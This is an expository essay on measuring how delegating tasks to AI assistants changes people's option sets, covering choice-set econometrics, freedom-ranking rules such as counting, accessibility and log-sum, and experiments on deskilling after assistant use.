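Here C is a set of options, P(C) is the share of people who have that set, and P(j | C) is the share of those people who choose option j. Adding up P(C) × P(j | C) over all possible sets gives P(j), the share of the population who choose j. Depending on the study, C may be the options people actually have or their consideration set, because a researcher who sees only choices cannot tell an option someone lacks from one that never came to mind.

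Suppose 100 managers each need to change one figure in a budget that an assistant built. All of them could ask the assistant to do it, and 20 make the change themselves. These invented populations would all produce that result:

| | Share able to make the change | Share of those who choose to | Share who make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have the option, few want it | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Half have it, some want it | 50% | 40% | 20% |
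| Few have it, all want it | 20% | 100% | 20% |

In the top row, every manager could work without the assistant, while in the bottom row 80 of them could not. The observed choices establish only that at least 20 have the option of working without it.

Observing people's choices at many different prices does not necessarily reveal which options they have. In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove that whenever people choose from limited sets that stay the same, a population with full sets and different tastes would make identical choices. To construct that second population, they rescale the values of the options each person has to between 0 and 1, keeping their order, and give every missing option a value between −2 and −1. The person now has every option but will never pick the ones that were missing, however low their prices fall.

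The same paper shows that if sets stay the same, economists can calculate the distribution of losses from a price change using people's choices, without knowing anyone's set. But delegation may change the sets, and then the calculation can be badly wrong. In Bhattacharya and Martin's example, a price rises from zero and a small group stops considering the product. Say the new price is £10 and the group is 5% of customers. The other 95% keep buying and are each £10 worse off. The average loss across all customers is £10.50 if the product was worth £20 to each person in the small group, and £109.50 if it was worth £2,000 to each of them, but purchases are the same in both cases. Even an exact count of the managers who can no longer edit their budgets would therefore not show how much they have lost.

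### Evidence that separates lacking an option from not wanting it

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes two ways to address this problem: stronger assumptions about how people choose and how their option sets form, or richer data. Most methods use some of each.

A large enough reward can reveal who has an option. Bhattacharya and Martin show that if a subsidy eventually makes an option better than every alternative for anyone who has it, the share who take it approaches the share who have it. If the share of managers who changed the figure themselves levelled off at 60% as the reward rose to £500, the other 40% presumably couldn't change it. This assumes that the reward doesn't alter which options people have, but £500 might persuade some managers to take a spreadsheet course. A short deadline would reduce that risk and make the study close to a behavioural test.

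Researchers can also measure consideration more directly, by surveying shoppers or tracking their eyes. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose*, caution that many such measures capture attention and only correlate with consideration. Another common approach uses one factor that affects whether people have or notice an option but not how much they want it, and another factor that does the reverse. Economists often struggle to find convincing examples of such factors. An AI assistant's developer could create the first kind by attaching an editing guide to a random half of the budgets the assistant delivers, as long as the guide changed managers' ability to edit but not their desire to.

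Abaluck and Adams-Prassl themselves use a difference in how people respond to prices. Consider someone who renews the same insurance plan every year. If she compares all the plans, a $100 increase in the price of her own should affect her decision to switch as much as a $100 cut in the price of all the others. If she looks around only when her own plan becomes bad enough, she will react to the increase and miss the cut. In the simplest version of their model, people either keep their default plan, numbered 0, without thinking, or consider every plan. Let μ be the probability of considering every plan, s the share of people who choose a given plan, and p its price. Then for any other plan j,

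∂ log μ / ∂p₀ = (1/s_j) × (∂s_j/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p_j)

If people consider every option, the two terms in the last brackets are equal and the right-hand side is zero. The formula gives only changes in μ. To find its level, one can assume that everyone would consider the alternatives if the default became expensive enough.

The method worked in a laboratory experiment in which participants chose from known subsets of ten goods. Using the choices alone, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl accurately estimated how often each good had been available. They then studied Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme, where over 90% of people stay in the same plan. They estimated that switching everyone to a cheaper plan by default would bring negligible benefits on average, but switching only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones. When people keep using the same AI assistant,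 it is similarly unclear whether they like it or have stopped looking at alternatives.

Bhattacharya and Martin object that the price test depends on assumptions about income. In their example, everyone considers every product, but the value of money differs between products, and the two price responses are still unequal. The responses can also be equal when people consider only some products, if prices don't affect which ones they consider. The laboratory result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions hold elsewhere.

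Repeated choices by the same person can also help show their choice set, meaning the options they consider. Someone who alternates between two breakfast cereals for months, for example, probably considers only those two. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, develop a method based on this idea. It requires at least three choices per person and a choice set that stays the same across them. They applied it to American households' cereal purchases and found that ignoring differences in choice sets gave biased estimates of how buyers respond to prices.

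The method requires everyone to have some chance of choosing every option in their set, which is awkward for delegation. In a limited record of choices, an option that somebody would use once in ten years, such as removing a withdrawn grant from a budget or eating during a fast, looks like one they don't have.

Researchers can assume much less if they accept a less precise answer. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) assume only a minimum size for each person's set of options, place no restrictions on how sets form, and work out which preferences could have produced the data. They studied how households chose the deductible on car insurance, which is the part of a claim the household pays itself. For more than three in four households, they could explain the choice only if the household chose from a limited set. That finding still depends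 on a model of how households weigh risk. They also could not tell from the data whether an insurer had failed to quote a deductible or the household had ruled it out for lack of money.

### Estimates of capability sets

A few studies have used similar methods to estimate capabilities in Sen's sense. *Estimating capabilities with random scale models* applies Dagsvik's approach to Italian women's freedom of movement, using a national survey on violence against women. The study groups women into levels by how many activities they take part in. Each woman has an unobserved capability set that may limit her to the lowest level, allow her a middle level or leave her unrestricted. A random scale model treats her observed level as her favourite from that set, with a random element for influences the researchers cannot see.

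According to the model, 23–25% of the women had restricted sets, and 15–17% would do more if nobody were restricted. The gap between those figures implies that some women lacked options they would not have used. A survey of activities would show no difference between them and women who stayed at home by choice.

With only two levels of activity, the model's central assumption is easy to see. The share of active women is then

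share active = share unrestricted × share of unrestricted women who want to be active

This is the same multiplication as in the table of managers. To separate the two factors, the researchers let some characteristics affect restrictions and others affect preferences. Comparing groups of women can then show the proportional change in each factor, but halving one factor and doubling the other would often fit the data equally well. The levels come from assuming that both factors follow standard S-shaped (logistic) curves. The survey also had no information on income or children, which the researchers acknowledge is an important limitation. Children might keep a woman at home or give her more reasons to go out.

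Latent-variable models estimate an unobserved quantity from several imperfect answers that are assumed to reflect it. Anand, Krishnakumar and Tran used one on the Argentine survey to find out whether capabilities affect life satisfaction. They included unobserved personality traits because an optimist may both feel happier and imagine more opportunities than someone else in the same situation. They used income and other social and economic characteristics to predict capabilities. Empathy, self-worth, autonomy in setting goals, discrimination, safety and stress all had statistically significant links with satisfaction. Reading those links as effects requires assuming that the characteristics used to predict capabilities influence satisfaction only through capabilities, which is a strong assumption for income. The model also corrects for optimism only to the extent that it captures personality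 correctly, and it relies on people's own reports of their options.

Gotoh and Kambayashi (2026), in *Empirical Challenges in the Capability Approach*, follow the same older people in Japan over time and compare their welfare when they go out with their welfare when they stay at home. Their fixed-effects model compares each person with themselves, which removes stable differences between people, such as a cheerful temperament. They treat the average difference in welfare as what a person would gain or lose by taking the other action, and use the gap as a measure of "unfreedom". Which social groups fared better depended heavily on the method of combining individual results, such as adding them up or looking at the worst-off.

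The comparison works only if nothing else that affects welfare changes along with going out. A person may stay in because she is ill and feel worse for the same reason. Comparing her with her healthier self would not remove that problem. Even when nothing else changes, the difference in welfare shows only what going out is worth to a person. Showing that she was not free to go takes a further argument, because she may have been able to go out, known that she would enjoy it, and still stayed in to finish a book.

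### The objection that nobody can measure unchosen options

Silva-Leander argued in 2011 that inferring people's options from their resources, choices or achievements conflicts with Sen's own view of people. Researchers have to infer these options because nobody can observe an unchosen option directly, and doing so requires a model of behaviour. The models they inherited from economics assume that people act consistently and predictably. Sen rejects that assumption because people can set themselves new goals and act on a commitment even at the expense of their own well-being. For example, a researcher can't tell from someone's supply of food that the person is about to fast. Silva-Leander proposed measuring autonomy instead, by looking at the moral content of people's choices and how they reach their decisions.

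Dagsvik, writing a year later, disagrees that choice theory is useless here. Random scale models do not require people to be perfectly predictable, because their random element covers influences the researcher can't see. He adds that judging welfare requires ranking functionings somehow, and that experts who did the ranking could be inconsistent too. His reply answers the complaint about predictability well, but it does not help with options that people have yet to invent, and the random element still has to follow an assumed pattern.

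An estimate for delegation can avoid part of the objection because it does not need the whole set of options. It measures how the chance of reaching each goal on a fixed list has changed, and for many of those goals a researcher can ask the person to try. The estimate does not cover anything missing from the list, so a claim that someone has "lost no options" should refer to the list. Measuring autonomy as well would be useful, but it would be a poor replacement for this estimate. It could show whether the manager thought carefully before handing over her budget, but not whether she can change it in March.

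### Which alternatives an assistant brings into view

The ambiguity between options people lack and options they overlook matters more when an assistant searches on their behalf. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the assistant also chooses. They took pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 American users already followed and had GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. A generic version received no information about the user, while a personalised version received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. For comparison, the researchers also picked a page from each pair at random.

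Both versions chose more popular pages than random picking did, and this tendency was stronger in the generic version. The personalised version's choices covered a narrower range of topics than the generic version's. All these effects were small, at most about a third of a standard deviation, but they are notable because the user already liked both pages in every pair.

In a second experiment, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150, and the researchers compared these choices with those that agents made for them. The results were more mixed. The generic agent again chose much more popular items than people did, but its selections were more varied. The personalised agent chose less popular items than people did, and its selections covered about as many topics, but the items were more similar to one another. Agents that picked one item at a time narrowed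 the selection more than those that picked everything at once.

When people chose for themselves, putting the catalogue in random order or in an order recommended by ChatGPT made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their selections were. This suggests that the differences came from handing over the choice, not from the display order. However, everyone could see all 150 items, and the study did not test what happens when an assistant shows someone only five.

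Malthouse and colleagues asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for lists of up to five brands in each of five product categories, repeating each request 40 times. Some large, established brands never appeared, including Craftsman and Black+Decker for cordless drills and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets. When the requests described a shopper's needs, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When the requests used phrases from the brands' marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%.

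The models could evidently retrieve both brands, but a shopper would have to know what to ask for. Under the two-stage formula, a shopper who relies on such a list may never buy a Craftsman drill, and her purchase record would look as though she disliked the brand. The researchers turned off web search and involved no shoppers, so their figures describe the lists, not anyone's consideration set. To find out whether delegation narrows what people think of, a study could ask users afterwards to name every alternative they had considered, and ask the same of people who had searched for themselves.

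## Turning an option set into a score

Once we have estimated a person's chance of reaching each goal on a list, we can compare two situations goal by goal. But a developer comparing thousands of delegated tasks will want one score for each task. Economists and philosophers have proposed many rules for ranking option sets, and some of these rules differ on whether the charity manager lost anything.

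*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) sorts the main rules by whether they assume the estimator knows nothing about the person's preferences, knows them exactly, or knows only a range of preferences the person could turn out to have.

### Counting

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked how to rank option sets without using any information about what the options are like. They proposed three axioms, or basic requirements:

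1. Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one they share, doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

Each axiom sounds reasonable, but together they allow only one ranking, in which the set with more options always offers more freedom. To see why, take four options, a, b, c and d. By axiom 1, {a} ties with {c}. By axiom 3, adding b to both preserves the tie, so {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Similarly, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}, and repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size tie. By axiom 2, {a, b} beats {a}. Adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} beats {a, c}, and so on for larger sets.

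Foster shows that the result depends mainly on axiom 1. When he weakens the other two axioms, the only rankings left are counting the options, counting them up to some maximum, and treating all sets as equal.

Côté (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, collects well-known objections to counting options. One is that some options are nearly identical. A traveller who can take a red car or a blue car seems to have less freedom than one who can take a car or a train. Another is that some options are worthless. In an example of Sen's, someone with an interesting life ahead gains no freedom from the option of being beheaded at dawn. Pattanaik and Xu themselves considered the counting rule naive. If every colour scheme counts as an option, a budget with locked formulas and six colour schemes could score higher than an editable budget with only one.

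Counting options also requires deciding how likely someone must be to succeed before they have an option. Suppose the manager in the charity table has an option if her chance of success is at least 0.5. She then has all eight options after building the model herself, but only three after delegating it and losing the assistant. With a threshold of 0.4, she has five after delegating and losing the assistant, because her chances of adding an income source and of handing the model over are both exactly 0.4. With a threshold of 0.2, she has all eight in both cases, so the measured loss is zero.

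### Accessibility and security

Côté avoids the threshold by letting an option belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. This degree is the option's accessibility, in effect the probability of attaining it, and the size of the set is the sum of these degrees. For the manager, the size is again 6.8 if she built the model herself and 4.0 if she delegated it and the assistant is gone.

Côté developed the idea to account for weakness of will. Willy and Regina can both spend the evening on job applications, logic problems or an essay, or go out drinking with friends. Both have resolved to work, but Willy nearly always gives in to temptation. Ordinary counting gives each of them four options, while Côté's sum gives Willy a lower total. If his friends leave town, he loses an option but may gain freedom overall. For example, if the accessibility of each of his three kinds of work rises from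 0.5 to 0.9, his total rises from 2.5 to 2.7. Similarly, a language learner might gain freedom overall when the assistant is unavailable for an hour, if she then finds it easier to write her own messages.

In the sum, reliability and variety are interchangeable. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a commentary on an earlier version of this work, points out that one fully accessible option can outrank several that are hard to access. For example, three goals with a 30% chance each score 0.9 in total, while one certain goal scores 1. That ranking seems right for someone who needs to be sure of getting something done, but less so for someone who enjoys having several things to attempt.

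Accessibility needs to be the chance of success given that the person tries, because some obstacles appear only when a person intends to act. Côté imagines an enemy who reads minds and blocks only what his victim intends to do. At any given moment, hardly anything stands in the victim's way, yet almost everything he attempts will fail. A software company could similarly let customers export their files freely but stall anyone trying to leave. Testing the export button on an ordinary day would then overestimate the manager's chance of switching.

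An option can also be easy to use but depend on somebody else's goodwill. Côté discusses Sen's example of Alice, who is disabled and needs help. In one version a local programme sends helpers; in another she employs well-paid servants who follow her instructions. She can do the same things in both, but only in the first could other people stop her. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, as a slave is unfree even under a kind master who never interferes. Côté proposes measuring this kind of security by how different the world would have to be for the option to disappear, and the slave would lose his options if the master changed his mind.

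A probability can miss the manager's dependence on the supplier, because the supplier may be very unlikely to withdraw the assistant or change its terms even though it has the power to do so. With the assistant, she can expect to reach 7.1 of her eight goals, but 3.1 of those depend on the supplier continuing to offer it on terms she can accept. Reporting 7.1 alongside the 4.0 she can expect to reach without the assistant would show this dependence.

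### Valuing a set by its best option

If a person's preferences are known and fixed, an economist would naturally start by valuing a set of options by its best option, a rule from consumer theory that Sen criticised. Under this rule, Jill, a graduate in Foster's paper who wants to be a civil engineer, is equally well off whether she can enter many professions or only civil engineering.

Suppose all eight of the manager's goals are equally valuable, and an option's value is the value of the goal multiplied by her chance of reaching it. Her best option is reading the forecast, which she is certain to manage whether or not she delegates, so the rule shows no loss from delegation. Now suppose fixing an error is worth five times as much as any other goal. If she built the model herself, her best option is worth 5 × 0.8 = 4. If she delegated it, fixing an error is worth only 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same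 as reading the forecast. Changing one weight has increased the loss from zero to three quarters.

Scoring an option set by its best option works well when someone will use the result once and knows exactly how. A best man who needs a speech by Saturday can reasonably judge an assistant by the best speech he could give with its help. The rule works badly for a budget that has to last a year, because the person will use it many times in ways they can't fully predict.

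### Not knowing what one will want

The economist David Kreps (1979) explained why people might value options they don't expect to use: they may not know what they will want later. Kenneth Arrow (1995) applied this approach to freedom, using the formula

value of set A = p₁ × u₁(A) + p₂ × u₂(A) + …

where p₁ is the probability that the person will turn out to have the first set of preferences, and u₁(A) is the value of the best option in A under those preferences.

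Foster illustrates this with Kamala, who wants films with dancing on some nights and films with fighting on others. One film is worth 5 to her on a dancing night and −5 on a fighting night. A second is worth −3 on a dancing night and 3 on a fighting night, and a third is worth 0 on either. If both kinds of night are equally likely, each film on its own has an average value of 0. But the first two together are worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4, because she can wait to see what mood she is in before choosing. Adding the third film leaves the value at 4, since it is never her favourite. The value an option adds therefore depends on which other options she has.

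We can also read the expected number of goals as a probability. Suppose that exactly one of the manager's eight goals will matter next month, and each is equally likely. Her chance of reaching it is 6.8/8 = 0.85 if she built the model and 4.0/8 = 0.50 if she delegated it and is now on her own. If she instead has a 65% chance of needing only to read the forecast, and a 5% chance of needing each of the other goals, her chances are 0.94 and 0.80. The loss from delegating is then 0.14 instead of 0.35, because she is less likely to need the things she can no longer do.

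Reading the sum this way also avoids a technical problem. Côté's options are complete courses of action, and a person can take only one. The charity table lists goals separately, so its sum would miss a restriction that only prevents the manager from combining two of them, such as the assistant refusing to update any budget she has edited. That restriction does no harm if she will need only one of the two goals.

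People often can't say how likely their future preferences are. Foster's comparison doesn't require those probabilities. It counts one set as offering at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference the person might have. Similarly, in the charity table, the manager is at least as likely to reach each goal if she built the model as she is after delegating it and losing the assistant, so no weighting of the goals could make delegation score higher. But compared with her situation before the task, delegation lowers her chance of switching software, so whether she has gained overall depends on the weights. If the other goals count equally, switching would have to matter almost four times as much as each of them to cancel out her gains.

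Foster's approach also connects counting with the best-option rule. He counts every option for which the set contains something at least as good, whatever the person's preferences turn out to be. This includes the options in the set itself. The resulting ranking is the same as the best-option rule's if only one preference is possible, and the same as counting's if every conceivable preference is possible. Counting is therefore a reasonable way to compare sets when we know nothing about what a person wants, but we usually know something about what a person wants when they have just asked for a budget.

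### The log-sum

Discrete-choice theory, the branch of economics that studies choices between separate alternatives, has a formula that is easier to estimate from data. It assumes that each option has a typical value, v, plus a random part that varies between people and occasions. Under the usual assumption about the random part, the average value of the best available option is, apart from a constant,

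score = ln(sum of exp(v) over the options)

Dagsvik proposes the sum inside the log-sum's logarithm as a measure of a person's capability set, partly because removing an option always lowers the sum, even if the person currently prefers something else. Tastes fluctuate, so the person might have preferred the removed option on another day.

Suppose the manager has three ways to get a figure in her budget changed. Asking the assistant has a value of 2, asking the treasurer 1, and changing it herself 0.

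| Options | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All three | ln(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) | 2.41 |
| All except doing it herself | ln(7.39 + 2.72) | 2.31 |
| All except the assistant | ln(2.72 + 1) | 1.31 |
| All three and a second, identical assistant | ln(7.39 + 7.39 + 2.72 + 1) | 2.92 |

Removing an option lowers the score by −ln(1 − P), where P is the share of occasions on which she would choose it. With these values, she would ask the assistant 67% of the time, ask the treasurer 24% and do the task herself 9%. Losing the ability to do it herself lowers the score by only 0.09. That reduction may be fair if she loses the ability for one ordinary afternoon, but it would be far too small if the values came from ordinary afternoons and she most needs the ability when the assistant and the treasurer are both unavailable.

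The last row shows a worse problem, because a second copy of the same assistant adds 0.51, more than five times what her own ability adds. The formula treats the random parts as independent, as if the copy gave her another chance of finding an assistant she likes that day, when in reality she would like both or neither.

Dagsvik describes a family of models that allow similar options to have related random parts. In one of them, the two assistants' terms, exp(2) + exp(2), become

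(exp(2/ρ) + exp(2/ρ))^ρ

where ρ lies between 0 and 1, and ρ² is 1 minus the correlation between the random parts. If ρ is 1, the score is still 2.92. A correlation of 0.75 makes ρ 0.5 and the score 2.65. As the correlation approaches 1, the score falls back towards 2.41 and the copy adds almost nothing. Researchers can estimate ρ from choices, but they first have to decide which options to group together.

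Dagsvik also converts differences in capability sets into money by calculating the income that would leave a person equally well off with a standard set. For example, if a £100 increase in cost lowers an option's value by 1, losing the assistant is equivalent to losing about £109. This makes the log-sum useful for comparing products. However, researchers usually estimate the values from people's choices, and it is often unclear from those choices which options people had.

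### Rewarding variety

Another way to deal with duplicates is to score the differences between options directly. In Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's theory of diversity, each feature of an option has a weight, and a set's score is the total weight of the features its options have, counting each feature only once. If travelling by car and travelling by train each have a weight of 3 and every colour has a weight of 0.1, a red car and a blue car together score 3.2, while a red car and an unpainted train score 6.1.

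It is hard to find a neutral way to decide how different two options are. The philosopher Ian Carter suggests looking at how much the actions and their effects overlap in space and time. Côté objects that watching a film, marking essays and playing chess are very different activities, even though someone at a computer can do any of them while hardly moving. Carter's test would therefore work poorly for AI assistants, since people delegate so much computer work to them. Côté suggests asking how likely people are to care which of two options they get. Researchers could ask this of a sample of charity managers, who would probably care little about colour schemes and a lot about whether they can edit formulas.

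Côté also suggests counting types of option and giving each type the accessibility of its most accessible member. The manager's eight goals might form four types: reading the model, changing it, sharing it, and doing without it by switching software or building another. If she built the model, the highest chances for these types are 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7, a total of 3.6 out of 4. If she delegated it and the assistant is gone, they are 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, a total of 2.7. Splitting "fix an error" into ten goals would no longer change the result. But in the delegated case, the method gives her 0.9 for changing the model even though she has only a 0.2 chance of fixing an error in it.

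Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, combine variety with value. They describe each option by how well it does on several aspects of life, such as nourishment and mobility, and compare two extreme views. On one, a set is worth as much as its best option. On the other, a person is free to reach a level of well-being only if they can reach it in every possible way, through any mix of the aspects that adds up to that level. Their compromise is

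score of set A = ∫ φ(v(a)) da

where the integral covers every combination a that is no better in any aspect than some option in A, v(a) is the combination's value, and φ sets how much extra weight goes to high values.

Their example has two aspects, and an option's value is the sum of its scores on them. Set A has one option, (10, 3). Set B has eight options that trade one aspect against the other, from (1, 8) to (8, 1). Set C has (2, 10) and (5, 5).

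| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Compromise, φ = v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 |
| Compromise, φ = v | 195 | 204 | 210 |
| Compromise, φ = √v | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.6 |

The compromise ranks A first if the values are squared, because A has one excellent option, and ranks B first if their square roots are taken, because B's value is spread evenly across its options.

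An option adds nothing to the score if it duplicates another or is worse than another in every aspect. A close variation adds only a little, so an assistant's developer could not raise the score much by adding minor variations. But the method requires a rating of every option on every aspect that matters, and Fayard and colleagues leave it to future work to find out which φ a person would want. With more than two aspects, the time their exact method takes roughly doubles with each additional option that isn't worse than another in every aspect, so large sets would need approximations.

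### Whether choice is valuable in itself

If Jill was going to become an engineer anyway and all other professions closed to her, many people would say she had lost something. Philosophers disagree about whether having a choice is valuable in itself or only because of what people can do with it.

Côté discusses Will Kymlicka's argument that if someone should be free to do something because doing it is important, that importance is already a sufficient reason to protect the freedom, and talk about how much freedom the person has overall adds nothing. For the charity, the complaint would be just that the manager can't edit her budget. Carter accepts this reasoning, but he believes that freedom is valuable as such, so he concludes that an option's contribution to freedom can't depend on how valuable the option is. Côté agrees that freedom has value in itself, and holds that better options make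 a person's freedom more valuable without increasing the amount of it. He adds that having options can help people learn what they value.

Kreps's argument from uncertainty explains much of the appeal of unchosen options without assuming that choice is valuable in itself. The two views lead to opposite conclusions only when someone is certain never to want an option. If the manager retires tomorrow and nobody will use her budget again, she loses nothing of value on Kreps's account when she can no longer edit it, but Carter could still say that she is less free. Most people who delegate a task are much less certain about the future, so both views would usually count the loss, though they might differ on how much weight to give an option with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being needed.

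More choice can also be a burden. Foster assumes that extra options have some positive value and that the effort of choosing among them doesn't outweigh that value. This assumption might not hold for a budget model with forty settings.

### Choosing a rule for delegated tasks

Comparing the chances goal by goal is a sensible first step. If one situation is at least as good for every goal, the direction of the change doesn't depend on how the goals are weighted. This was true for the manager once the assistant had gone, when having built the model herself was at least as good for every goal. A score is still useful for measuring the size of the change.

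For that purpose, the expected number of goals is a good default. It has no threshold, and researchers can calculate it by adding the success rates in a trial. Grouping the goals by type is a useful check when the list covers some activities in much more detail than others. A threshold is better when there is a real standard to meet. For example, someone who runs a payroll needs to get it right nearly every time, and two tasks with a 50% chance of success don't replace one she can rely on. The log-sum suits a company that can observe many people choosing between rival products, provided it groups similar products. The compromise rule may be worth using when there are only a few options and people agree on which aspects matter.

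All of these scores involve value judgements, starting with which goals to list and how finely to divide them. How likely the manager is to need each goal is partly a factual question, and records from similar charities could help answer it. How much each goal matters is for her to decide, or for the trustees where the charity's money is at stake. An unweighted sum is also a value judgement, because it treats reading the forecast and being able to leave the supplier as equally important.

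## Testing what people can do once the assistant is taken away

The scores above used invented probabilities. The most direct way to estimate real ones is to have people attempt the goals and count how many succeed. If 60 out of 100 charity managers can remove a grant from their budget models within an hour, the attainment probability for managers like them is about 0.6. In an unassisted test, people make these attempts after losing access to the assistant.

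### Running the test

Once researchers have fixed the list of goals, they give every participant a pre-test with no assistant. For the charity managers, this might be three small tasks on an unfamiliar spreadsheet, such as correcting a total. Anyone who lacks the basic skills should leave the study at this point, before the groups start to differ. The pre-test also makes the later comparison more precise, because researchers can adjust for how well each person did at the start.

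The researchers then assign the managers at random to three groups:

1. Managers who build the budget model themselves and take the final test without an assistant.
2. Managers who delegate the model and take the final test without an assistant.
3. Managers who delegate the model and keep the assistant for the final test.

These groups match the last three columns of the charity table. Comparing the third group with the second shows how many of the managers' options depend on the assistant. Comparing the second with the first gives something close to the skilling effect, which *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines as how well people decide without an algorithm after using it repeatedly, minus how well they would have decided if they had never had it. A negative effect is called deskilling and a positive one upskilling.

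For a budget, though, managers who delegated differ from the others both in having had less practice and in using a spreadsheet that somebody else designed. Researchers can separate these effects by setting some of the final tasks in each manager's existing spreadsheet and others in one that nobody in the study has seen.

The managers then use their budgets as usual for a while before being tested. This delay should end on a date that matters to them, such as the March meeting. Most studies skip it and test people within minutes. An exception is *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), in which 55 computing students wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the web search group 69%. When the students answered questions about the work without seeing their code, the ChatGPT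 group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. This suggests that a gap of this kind can last at least a couple of days, although recalling a program is not the same as being able to alter it.

In the final test, each manager attempts several goals in random order and gets a fresh copy of the file each time, so that one botched repair doesn't affect the next attempt. Few people would give up a working day for each of eight goals, so each manager could attempt two or three drawn at random from the list, and the researchers could pool the results.

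Researchers also have to decide whether to warn participants that the assistant will be taken away. A warning may lead participants to study what the assistant made. Real users seldom get much notice when a service fails or a subscription lapses, so a test without warning is usually more realistic.

Whether an attempt succeeds is the main thing to record, but three other measurements help to explain it:

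- **Time.** Two groups may succeed equally often while one takes much longer, and the slower group would lose the option under a tighter deadline.
- **Giving up.** A manager who stops after a minute may have been able to do the job. Recording this separately helps to distinguish ability from willingness.
- **The person's own forecast.** Before each attempt, the manager says how likely she is to succeed. If a group's average forecast is 80% and only half of them succeed, many of them believe they have options that they lack.

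### Fractions and reading

Liu and colleagues, whose study supplied the earlier example of 77% and 71% success rates, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each experiment, people worked through a series of problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had access to the problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on the same three final problems alone. A session lasted about 15 minutes.

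| Experiment | People analysed (AI, no AI) | Solved after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 185, 120 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 308, 277 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 85, 83 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to make sure everyone left could do basic fractions. But people with the assistant could pass that check by copying its answers. The rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group probably kept more people who were already bad at fractions.

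In the second experiment, everyone did three easy problems before the assistant appeared, and Liu and colleagues excluded people who got all three wrong. This time they lost similar shares of the two groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the people working alone a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the assistant did, in case the sudden change of screen had put people off. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. It was still statistically significant, and about the same among people who had solved all three early problems.

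The skipped problems are harder to interpret. Pay didn't depend on correct answers and wrong answers weren't penalized, so skipping a problem was largely a choice not to try. The difference in skipping was significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second. Of the problems people attempted in the second experiment, those who had used AI solved about 79% and the others 83%. That gap of 4 points, compared with 6 overall, suggests that some of the loss was in willingness to try. The comparison doesn't fully separate willingness from ability, because people probably skip problems they would have got wrong. Paying for correct answers in the final test would show how much of the difference remains when people have a reason to try.

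Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly took answers went on to solve 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by the control group, who had worked alone. However, people chose how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues caution that the pattern is not necessarily causal. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the assistant at all, so they had practised much as the control group had, yet they solved 89% of the final problems. They were probably more able or more determined from the start, even though the early problems showed no significant difference between the groups. People who ask for hints may also differ in ability or determination from people who take answers. To find out whether hints protect people's ability to solve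 problems alone, researchers would have to assign some participants at random to an assistant that gives only hints.

### Learning a programming library

Most people in the fraction experiments had learned the skill they were using at school. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning something new. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before, and half had an assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used.

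According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

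The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. If so, delegation may reduce the charity manager's chance of fixing a broken formula more than her chance of reading the forecast, as in the invented table.

Screen recordings showed large differences between styles of use:

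| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

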